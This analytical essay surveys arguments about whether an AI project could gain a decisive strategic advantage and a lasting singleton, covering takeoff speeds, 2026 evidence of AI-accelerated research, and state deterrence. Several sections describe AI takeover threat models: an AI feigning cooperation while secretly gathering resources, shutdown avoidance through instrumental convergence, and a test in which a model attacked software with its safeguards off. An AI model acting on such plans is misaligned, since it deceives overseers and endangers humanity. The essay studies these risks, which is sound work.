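"Capability" has no natural unit. A project whose AI does 64 times as much research per day as its rival's does not necessarily have 64 times the rival's military strength, and may have none. The formula also compares the leader with only one rival, while a decisive strategic advantage is an advantage over everybody. If the leader is 64 times as capable as each of a hundred rivals, it has 64 parts out of 164, or 39 per cent of the total.

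Rivals can also copy the leader's approach, though Bostrom suggests that even a competitor who watched the leader closely might need months to switch to it. Larks, a member of Grace's reading group, doubted this because a government that could watch a project that closely could perhaps take its code and run it the same day. Another member, Daniel Filan, replied that the government might need time to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might be written for different hardware. Filan's points are reasons to expect a delay, though not necessarily one of six months.

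Other factors could narrow or widen the gap. Published research helps followers, as does a government that taxes, regulates or seizes the leading project. Bostrom expects governments to try this if they see an intelligence explosion coming. They would have little trouble finding a big project, but they might miss a small one designed from the outset to be secret. A project staffed largely by copies of one AI might keep its lead more easily, because it might avoid the leaks that occur in human organisations when people change jobs or loyalties.

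Physical bottlenecks limit the growth. An AI researcher that thinks quickly may still have to wait for chips, electricity or experimental results. If nine-tenths of the work became instantaneous and the remaining tenth took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times faster. The weekly doublings in the last row would require almost every part of the process to keep speeding up together for half a year.

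### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued over much of this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that one AI could rise from obscurity to dominance by rewriting itself. He argued that earlier inventions had made people more productive without improving the brains behind them, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would be improving the inventor, which could set off the intelligence explosion that Good had described. As evidence that small changes in design can matter enormously, he pointed out that human brains resemble chimpanzee brains in most respects, yet humans have reached the Moon.

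Hanson expected growth to be rapid but widely shared. The Industrial Revolution cut the economy's doubling time from roughly a thousand years to about fifteen, but Britain, which industrialized first, did not come to rule the world. (By the formula above, a thirty-year lead with a fifteen-year doubling time is only a factor of four.) Innovations leaked, and other countries bought or copied what they could not invent. Hanson also thought that an intelligent system owes most of its power to a great stock of knowledge and many small improvements, which no isolated team could produce.

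One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team in the 1960s set out to build tools that would make it better at building tools. The team invented the mouse but did not get far ahead of the rest of the industry. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had sped up only a small part of the work, because the engineers still had to do the thinking.

The two also disagreed about whether anyone could still discover a change to an AI's overall design, or architecture, that would put one team far ahead. In a passage Grace reproduces, Hanson recalls nine years as an AI researcher and writes, "I never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference". Those nine years ended in the early 1990s, long before today's systems.

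Later developments support parts of both positions. Large language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, and several companies have built comparable ones by similar methods, which is closer to what Hanson expected. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an online essay, notes that Yudkowsky was at first sceptical of deep learning and imagined an AI closer to an old-fashioned chess engine, which would need no lengthy training and might go from human level to superintelligence in hours or weeks. The essay predicts that language models will take months or years, so several projects could be taking off at once. But language models now do much of the work of building their successors, as in the loop Yudkowsky described.

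### Gradual takeoff and the size of the world

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is the best-known advocate of a gradual takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He argues that an AI capable of transforming the economy will have predecessors that are nearly as good. People will already be using those to make money and do research, so any leader that pulls away will be pulling away from a world that is itself speeding up. Grace makes a related point about the early part of the takeoff Bostrom describes, when most improvements to the project's AI still come from people outside the project. If outsiders can improve that AI quickly, they are probably improving other things just as fast.

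A gradual takeoff may still be quick. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. In the model, clearly superhuman systems follow within another year.

In a guest section of Grace's post, Christiano estimated that a small project with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. World output in 2014 was about $80 trillion a year, so a billion dollars was one part in 80,000. With a 10,000-fold gain, the project would produce as much as a $10 trillion economy, an eighth of the total. Christiano acknowledged in the comments that this was still a modest fraction, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave the project smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought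 such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

To be 10,000 times as productive as the rest of the world, a project would need to be a little over thirteen doublings ahead. That is a lead of more than thirteen months if productivity doubles every month, or more than thirteen years if it doubles every year.

The reading group's main reply was that a project wouldn't need half the world economy to take over the world. One member, diegocaleiro, suggested that it might only have to overcome certain armies, or steal wealth faster than others created it. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that a firm that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to succeed in confiscating everyone else's. He took more seriously the possibility that a resource that had been a tiny part of the economy, such as the capacity to do AI research,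 might suddenly become most of what matters. A company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could then hold 90 per cent without having grown.

The starting point has also risen since 2014. A developer that spends $100 billion a year needs a 100-fold gain, just under seven doublings, to reach the same $10 trillion. That weakens Christiano's estimate as an objection to the idea that one of the largest companies could get decisively ahead. It also makes a secret basement project less likely to win, and a company that spends $100 billion a year is hard for governments to overlook.

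Christiano also argues that firms normally sell or license a new technology because it earns more when many people use it. Grace observes that whoever invented writing would have been foolish to keep it secret in the hope of seizing power, even though writing must have looked like a good way to speed up further invention. AI developers' behavior has mostly fit this argument. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) describes a cycle in which the leading companies sell access to their models and use the revenue to buy more computing power, while competition from open-source models holds prices down. However, a company can sell access to an AI and still keep the techniques that produced it to itself.

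### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the growth would last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, keeping up the steady doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as it had in the early 1970s. He adds that a process with many stages can go no faster than its slowest stage allows, and that computers run into limits of energy and materials. He also points out that huge increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains in performance, in fields such as chess and weather forecasting.

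The fact that ideas get harder to find does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion, because an AI can also do more research as it improves. Suppose that each doubling of capability doubles the amount of research the AI can do, and that the first doubling takes twelve months. If each further doubling requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, and progress keeps accelerating until something else stops it. If each requires three times as much work, the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven. Thorstad's argument applies fully to this second case.

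Linear gains are also less reassuring than they seem, because a steady rise in Elo rating, the measure of chess players' strength, multiplies a player's odds against an opponent who doesn't improve. A lead of 400 points means winning about nine times in ten, or odds of about 10 to 1. Another 400 points raises the odds to about 100 to 1.

Thorstad argues against a long, sustained explosion, but a decisive lead might require much less. Seven or thirteen doublings followed by a permanent halt could be enough if only one project achieved them and it kept its lead for long enough. His objections are strongest against the weekly doublings in the table and weaker against a few years of unusually rapid growth.

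### Kokotajlo's soft takeoff and its flaw

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's picture for the sake of argument. He used "soft takeoff" to mean that AI brings something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He gave at least a 30 per cent chance that one project or AI could still gain a decisive strategic advantage.

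Kokotajlo started from military history. By 1860, ironclad steamships had made the best warships of 1850 obsolete. He thought that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have defeated the whole world of thirty years earlier. If technology advances 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months should give the same advantage as thirty years did then, and leads of that length are common in the technology industry.

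Kokotajlo had to explain how a leader could keep its lead while the rest of the world together produced far more ideas. His model gives every project access to all public ideas as well as the private ones it has hoarded. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most ideas to work with, makes the fastest progress and adds to its hoard faster than anyone else, without having to outproduce the rest of the world. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research, because they would still depend on human institutions. He also argued that investors would tolerate years of losses. Britain had failed to keep its industrial secrets, but he thought an AI company would leak much less than a whole economy. The lagging projects might unite, but he thought they would find sharing research harder than organising an embargo, and a successful coalition would itself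 be a project that could get decisively ahead.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 100 ideas its rival lacks, and the rival gains 50 ideas a year, the leader is two years ahead. If progress then speeds up tenfold everywhere, the rival gains 500 ideas a year, and the same 100 ideas put the leader only about ten weeks ahead. To stay two years ahead, the leader would need 1,000 ideas its rival lacks.

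Projects that share nothing and rely on their own discoveries are like identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the time gap stays the same. If most of the acceleration comes from ideas that everyone can use, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the time gap shrinks.

The doubling-time calculation is open to the same mistake. Rapid progress gives the leader a decisive advantage only to the extent that the progress is not shared with other projects. The table keeps the lead at six months while the doubling time falls from a year to a week. That is right if each project's growth comes from its own AI, as Yudkowsky imagined. If the growth comes mainly from shared ideas, both projects speed up together. A leader that starts half a doubling ahead is still half a doubling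 ahead when capability doubles monthly. Its lead is then two weeks instead of six months, and it is 1.4 times as capable as the other project instead of 64 times.

Kokotajlo still believes that leads of a few months to three years are common and that one would probably be decisive if it lasted through a soft takeoff. But he now thinks it is much harder to make a lead last that long, except perhaps in a takeoff where a single corporation did around 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research from the beginning. His review also quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major world power could pull ahead and win a war, so they disagree only about companies. Kokotajlo replies that a company need not fight its government if it can gain control of it, for instance by lobbying with the help of advanced AI.

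### Evidence from 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

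The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the growth rate at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence against Thorstad in the short run.

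Outsiders cannot check all of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. The redactions are themselves a small piece of evidence about leads. Anthropic evidently believes that it knows things its rivals do not, and it is hoarding them, much as in Kokotajlo's model.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capability depends on both computing power and methods, so if computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better methods, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or between four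 and nine times. Cotra raises this to roughly ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. Each step is uncertain, but the calculation shows how a roughly tenfold speed-up in labour could only double overall progress.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this judgement on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

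Doubling its speed widens a leader's lead only if rivals do not match it. Suppose the leader starts six months ahead and then moves at twice the old speed for a year while its rival's speed stays the same. The rival would then need eighteen months to reach the leader's current position. If both had doubled their speed, the rival would need three months, half the original lead.

The evidence on whether Anthropic is outpacing its rivals is mixed. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. This might mean Anthropic was speeding up more than the rest, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two other possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

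Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026. By the end of November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, since AI can help produce models without changing the overall rate of progress. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement that would show a change since October.

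OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents that are speeding up the company's research, although their performance remains uneven. Its measures include lines of code changed, research experiments and OpenAI's own capability index. The uneven performance fits Thorstad's argument about slow stages, though the stages that are slow today may soon speed up.

So at least three leading developers rely heavily on AI to build AI, and only one of them has an outside estimate of a twofold acceleration. This is very different from one project taking off while the others stand still. But the evidence does not show that the three are moving at the same speed either, because the accounts of Google DeepMind and OpenAI come from the companies themselves.

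Open-weight models are further behind. Their developers publish the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The best are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months. If capability doubled every six months, a three-month lead would make the leader 1.4 times as capable, and even if it doubled every month, the leader would be eight times as capable. Open-weight models also give all other competitors a minimum level of capability to start from. A leader has to outdo everyone who can download and improve one of these models, as well as the original developers.

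The real gap may be larger than the public one, however, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's models still show steady progress apart from a single jump if only the public ones are counted, but not once the internal ones are included. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says the companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary user has. Two groups with the same model could therefore differ greatly in what they can do with it.

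### From a benchmark lead to a strategic one

A benchmark gap shows that one model does better than another on a set of tasks. It can't be used as the ratio in the doubling-time formula, because twenty extra points on an index do not correspond to any fixed amount of research or production. Gaps also shrink artificially when several models approach the maximum score on a test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

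A better model may not give anyone more power over the rest of the world, either. Grace points out that an AI could do more work than all of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, if thousands of customers with different aims each controlled some of the copies. To gain one, a leader would have to control what its AI does and turn the AI's work into something rivals could not resist. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists some of the difficulties. New weapons need energy, materials and physical tests, and armed forces need time to adopt them. A country under attack may also be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons that survived the first strike. The leader would need some way to destroy those weapons, stop their owners from using them, or survive their use, and scores on coding or mathematics tests would not show that it had one.

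Still, small advantages have sometimes been enough. In Grace's reading group, Joshua Fox cited Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred men each. Other members objected that the conquests owed much to European diseases and that large numbers of local people had joined the invaders. Kokotajlo replied that an AI might also find allies, perhaps by advising one side in a war between human factions. The Spanish lead in weapons would have been a poor predictor of the result, since so much depended on divisions among the conquered peoples.

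This limits what anyone can infer from a benchmark gap, whether narrow or wide. If Kokotajlo's correction is right, it would be more useful to know what share of strategically relevant research happens inside one company, how much of it stays secret, and how long a rival would need to reproduce it. METR's public estimates of acceleration do not directly measure any of these.

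## Would a decisive lead be turned into a singleton?

An agent that could take over the world might choose not to. Bostrom treats this choice as a separate step in the argument. In *Superintelligence* he lists several reasons why human organisations tend to hold back, and he suspects that most of these reasons would apply less strongly to an AI, or not at all.

The leader could form a singleton without traditional conquest, leaving existing governments in place as long as none of them could challenge it. Because a lead may be temporary, even a leader with no wish to rule might form one for fear of what its rivals would do if they caught up.

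### Why people hold back

Most people and governments benefit less from each additional unit of wealth or territory than from the one before, which makes them cautious. Bostrom observes that people rarely bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and that states rarely risk all their territory for a 10 per cent chance of expanding tenfold. On average, either bet would leave the gambler with as much as before, so an agent that valued every unit equally would be indifferent to both. If the chance of success in the second bet rose to 11 per cent, that agent would accept it, but most governments would still refuse.

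People also follow rules that forbid certain acts whatever the benefits, and often do what their role seems to demand without trying to maximise anything. Uncertainty restrains them too. Successful revolutions often disappoint the people who started them, which is a reason to hesitate before doing something irreversible and untried.

Members of a group that is about to seize power also have to worry about one another. Suppose sixty members of a group of a hundred could take control and exclude the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could exclude fifteen more. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to defend the existing rules from the start.

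### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Bostrom uses this period as a rough analogy for a decisive lead in AI. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, wanted the United States to launch or threaten a first strike before the Soviet Union could build a bomb. In 1946 the American government proposed a milder plan, the Baruch Plan, under which it would have given up its monopoly. An international agency under the United Nations would have controlled nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium, and no permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed action against a country that broke the rules. Stalin saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and rejected the plan.

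Either policy might have led to a singleton if it had worked. The United States tried only the milder one and then let its monopoly lapse, which suggests that a state can have a great military advantage without using it to seize supreme power.

It is less clear that the advantage was decisive. In Katja Grace's reading group, Joshua Fox suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly building more. Another member, Lumifer, doubted this because the Soviet Union had good air defences and had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few cities might only have prompted it to overrun the rest of Europe. If Lumifer is right, American restraint is weak evidence about how a state with a decisive advantage would behave, because the United States did not have one.

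The comparison with AI has other limits. An atomic war of conquest would have killed enormous numbers of people, and Bostrom thinks the moral, economic and political consequences would have been almost unthinkable. He then imagines a country so far ahead that it could disarm every other nation at the press of a button without hurting anyone, or persuade most of their people to lay down their arms. Leaders who would never have bombed Moscow might press that button. Bostrom is not sure there would be a good moral objection if they did so to set up a fair and representative world government.

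Atomic bombs were also no help in governing conquered territory, whereas an advanced AI might do the work of soldiers, police and administrators as well as design weapons. Because bombs have no goals, the decision in the 1940s about whether to turn the nuclear lead into a singleton lay entirely with people.

### A takeover by an AI

The restraints that apply to people may not apply to an AI. It might have goals for which more resources are always useful. It might predict the results of a takeover more accurately than any government could, and if it acts as a single agent, it has no fellow conspirators to betray it. Larks, another member of the reading group, thought that the United States would probably have refused a gamble with even odds of world domination or destruction, but that an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it.

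Chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* outlines how a takeover might proceed. After an intelligence explosion, the AI prepares in secret, perhaps behaving cooperatively while it gains access to money, computing power and human helpers. Once it is strong enough not to need secrecy, it acts openly. It might then attack humanity, or it might be so secure that it ignores people, who die because its construction projects destroy their habitat. Bostrom warns against taking the details too seriously, since a superintelligence could probably find a better plan than any human can imagine.

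The outline describes how an AI might take over, assuming that it already wants power and that no other system is close to its level. It leaves the motive for a later chapter. Similarly, Bostrom's comparison with human organisations does not establish that a particular AI would lack their caution and scruples, only that one could.

### Instrumental convergence

The usual explanation of the motive is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reasons to pursue the same means. An AI meant to cure cancer and one meant to prove theorems could both use more computing power, and neither can succeed if someone switches it off first. An AI might therefore seek power even if nobody gave it that goal.

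Several researchers have tried to prove versions of this idea. A simple example illustrates the reasoning in one well-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues. A machine can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If four different rewards are assigned to the four outcomes at random, getting the highest reward requires staying on in three cases out of four. If staying on offered ninety-nine outcomes instead of three, it would be best 99 per cent of the time.

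Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that such results fall well short of what the argument for AI takeover requires. He distinguishes three claims, which for the case of power amount to the following:

- Goal realisation: power would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would pursue it to such a degree that success would permanently disempower humanity.

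Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone who argues that an AI would take over the world must show both that power would be useful to it and that it would care so little about the consequences that it would accept humanity's disempowerment to get that power.

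Turner's theorem concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and a machine that prefers to stay on would not necessarily overthrow governments to do so. Developers also do not choose rewards at random. In the example, they could deliberately pick one of the 25 per cent of assignments that favour shutting down. Choosing well may be much harder in a real system, but Thorstad says that this needs a separate argument.

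A 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares divides the universe into regions and lets a superintelligence move resources between them to maximise their total value by its own standards. If the AI is indifferent to the region where people live, it has no reason to leave anything there that it could use elsewhere. This result depends on the AI's indifference, which the model does not explain.

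Thorstad also finds it odd to treat an agent as clever enough to overpower humanity yet too simple to grasp the reasons against doing so. He notes that existing systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements. Recent evidence suggests that this ability offers limited protection. The UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in a July 2026 test with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. The same model often judged such attacks harmful when asked about them separately. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the institute's incident report as part of its evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Attacking a software project is still far from pursuing a goal to the point of catastrophe.

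The theorems matter less if only one system has a decisive lead. The outcome then depends on that system's goals, and evidence about how its developers trained it and how it behaves is more useful than a proof about most possible goals.

### Bargaining and conquest

Even an AI that wants power might do better by making a deal. War is risky and destroys things both sides want, and an AI could perhaps grow very rich through lawful trade. It might also support property rights because it would need them for protection against other AIs, including newer and stronger ones.

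Suppose two sides are dividing resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 30 and give the rest to the winner. If each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 35 from fighting. Any peaceful division that gives both sides more than 35 is better for both.

Now suppose the stronger side has a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 of the 100 at stake. The stronger side can expect 0.99 × 99 = 98.01 from fighting, and the weaker side can expect 0.99. A deal can still leave both sides better off, but only if it gives the weaker side between 0.99 and 1.99. Overwhelming power therefore leaves a small incentive to compromise, but the weaker side has almost nothing to gain by it. If the weaker side also cannot challenge the arrangement, the stronger side may already be a singleton, even though nobody has fought.

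Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a similar bargain between humanity and an AI that does not care about it. People have leverage if the AI needs something they supply, such as labour, or if they can impose costs on it when negotiations fail. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people. Let γ be the cost they could impose, also as a fraction of its full output, and let x be the share of all resources that people need in order to be as well off as they were before AI. The AI will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before only if

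x < 1 − θ + γ

For example, suppose AI has made resources ten times as productive when people use them, so people need only 10 per cent of them to live as well as before. If the AI could produce 80 per cent of its output alone, it would give up as much as 20 per cent of the resources to keep people's cooperation. If it could produce 95 per cent alone, it would give up at most 5 per cent, unless people could also inflict losses on it. To secure their 10 per cent, people would have to be able to inflict losses of more than 5 per cent of the AI's output. This becomes harder as its output grows, because a loss equal to 10 per cent of its output today would equal only 1 per cent after a tenfold increase.

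Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that AI will become more independent of people as it becomes more capable. If people always find new tasks that AI needs them to do, they will keep some leverage. An AI that no longer needs people might also leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that they would lose nothing in that case, as long as the AI did not want anything they had. But an AI with open-ended goals would probably want their land, energy and materials, since it could use them. It could get these without violence by outbidding people for them.

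An AI that is growing stronger also cannot credibly promise that it will still keep today's terms when nobody can enforce them. People who expect worse terms later may therefore prefer to halt its development now, even if both sides would gain from a binding promise. Political scientists have long used the same reasoning to explain why a declining state might attack a rising one.

### The state-led route

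A government might try to use a lead in AI before any AI acts on its own. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage. His main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with weapons twenty to thirty years more advanced defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would give as large an advantage as the coalition had.

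Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would hold even against nuclear-armed states. Better sensors might find their submarines and mobile launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that survived. The Gulf War doesn't support this claim, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. The attacker would also need almost perfect success, since a strike that destroyed 99 per cent of an arsenal of 500 warheads would leave five.

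The victors in the Gulf War also stopped short of using their full advantage. The coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power, and he ruled for another twelve years.

Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies to use its lead to enforce safety norms and stop dangerous AI from spreading, not for the United States to conquer the world. He proposes that once an American victory was clear, the United States would offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs. He fears that a dictator with the same lead would use robotic soldiers and police to rule without any risk of a coup or a revolt.

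An alliance that could enforce its rules on everyone indefinitely would have much of the power that defines a singleton, even if it used that power lightly. Aschenbrenner's precedent is the American-backed effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but that effort was partly an agreement between rivals. Five countries already had the bomb when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and the Soviet Union was one of the treaty's sponsors.

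Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage as a separate challenge for an American national project. The project would also have to stay ahead, avoid war, keep its AI under control and prevent an authoritarian takeover at home. They rate the risks of war, loss of control and harmful lock-in as high for such a project.

### Deterrence by sabotage

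Countries that expect a rival to dominate them may try to prevent it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will threaten to sabotage any AI project that endangers their survival. The methods range from covert interference with a model's training to physical attacks on data centres. Rivals would have reason to intervene whether or not they expected the project to control its AI, since a controlled superintelligence could dominate them and an uncontrolled one could endanger everybody. The paper calls the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If it worked, no state would get far enough ahead to form a singleton.

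The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate *after* an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable victory must be before a nuclear first strike is worth attempting:

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the attacker's loss from the attempt itself. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, victory must be worth at least 122 when π is 90 per cent, and at least 9,100 when π is 10 per cent. Attacking a state that can reliably retaliate is therefore very unattractive. The paper argues that the loser of a race to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks, could not retaliate in this way, because the winner would dominate it completely. Fearon's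 argument casts doubt on this, since a loser whose nuclear weapons survived could still retaliate. But if the paper is right, sabotage has to succeed before the race ends.

The threatening state must therefore be able to see how far its rival has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal acknowledges. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* identifies a related assumption behind stopping AI by force, which is that outsiders can detect and interrupt some stage of progress in time to prevent AI that is smarter than humans.

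Barnett and Scher, who work at the same institute, add that AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals, yet open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the projects. Training an advanced model currently takes many thousands of specialised chips, which makes large projects fairly easy to find and disrupt, but this could change.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider deterrence a promising alternative to a race because it slows both sides down. But they warn that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the stand-off would be dangerously unstable. With Rendall, they later doubted that either China or the United States would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looked harmless. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage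 of AI probably won’t work*, is also sceptical. Rendall and colleagues still think a state might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if its rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the proposal by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. This is a good reason to expect attempts at sabotage but a weaker reason to expect them to succeed, and a failed attempt might prompt the leading state to use its advantage sooner.

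### People or an AI in control

A state could win the race to build superintelligence but fail to control it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) traces much of the disagreement about racing to this possibility. Supporters of what it calls the dominance doctrine expect the winner to keep control of its superintelligence, which it could use to disarm its rivals and shut down their AI programmes. Supporters of the extinction doctrine expect similarly fast progress but think the winner would lose control. The AI might then become what Rendall and colleagues call the "hierarch", the power at the top of the international order.

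Bostrom contrasts human organisations with AI, but people who commanded a superintelligence would fall between the two. They might still have limited ambitions and moral scruples, but if the AI obeyed them and could replace soldiers, police and officials, they would no longer need thousands of people who might refuse to cooperate.

| What might prevent a takeover | United States, 1945–49 | People who control a superintelligence | A superintelligence with its own goals |
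|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns and aversion to risk | Strong | Weaker if success is almost certain | Depends on its goals |
| Internal dissent | Strong | Weak if AI replaces soldiers and officials | Absent if all its copies act as one |
| Moral restraint | Strong against a first strike | Weaker if nobody has to die | Depends on its goals |
| Cost of conquest | Very high | Low if the lead is large enough | Low if the lead is large enough |

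Mohseni's model also applies to a human-run singleton, except that the stronger party is the group that controls the AI. Everyone else has to rely on that group's goodwill, or on having something it needs. Amadori and colleagues point out that a state that won the race might not remain stable internally, so a small faction could end up with the powers that a whole government had set out to acquire.

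## Would a singleton be permanent, and could anyone tell?

A group or an AI that gained supreme power would still have to keep it, and the most repressive governments of the past century mostly failed to. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for about four years, the Nazis ruled Germany for twelve, and the Communists ruled Russia for seventy-four. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, longer than any of them. Whether a singleton would last much longer depends on what ended those regimes and whether advanced AI could prevent it.

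### Why past regimes ended

According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, totalitarian regimes have fallen through some combination of foreign competition, internal resistance and succession problems. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. The Soviet Union collapsed a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

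The economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or were merely unlucky. His chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" appeared in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and he posted extracts on Econlib (2005). He notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao. To last, a regime needs successors as committed as its founders. But while freer countries exist, it must either expose its future leaders to outside influences, which weaken their commitment, or fall dangerously behind. Caplan therefore fears any technology that solves the succession problem, and any political movement towards world government.

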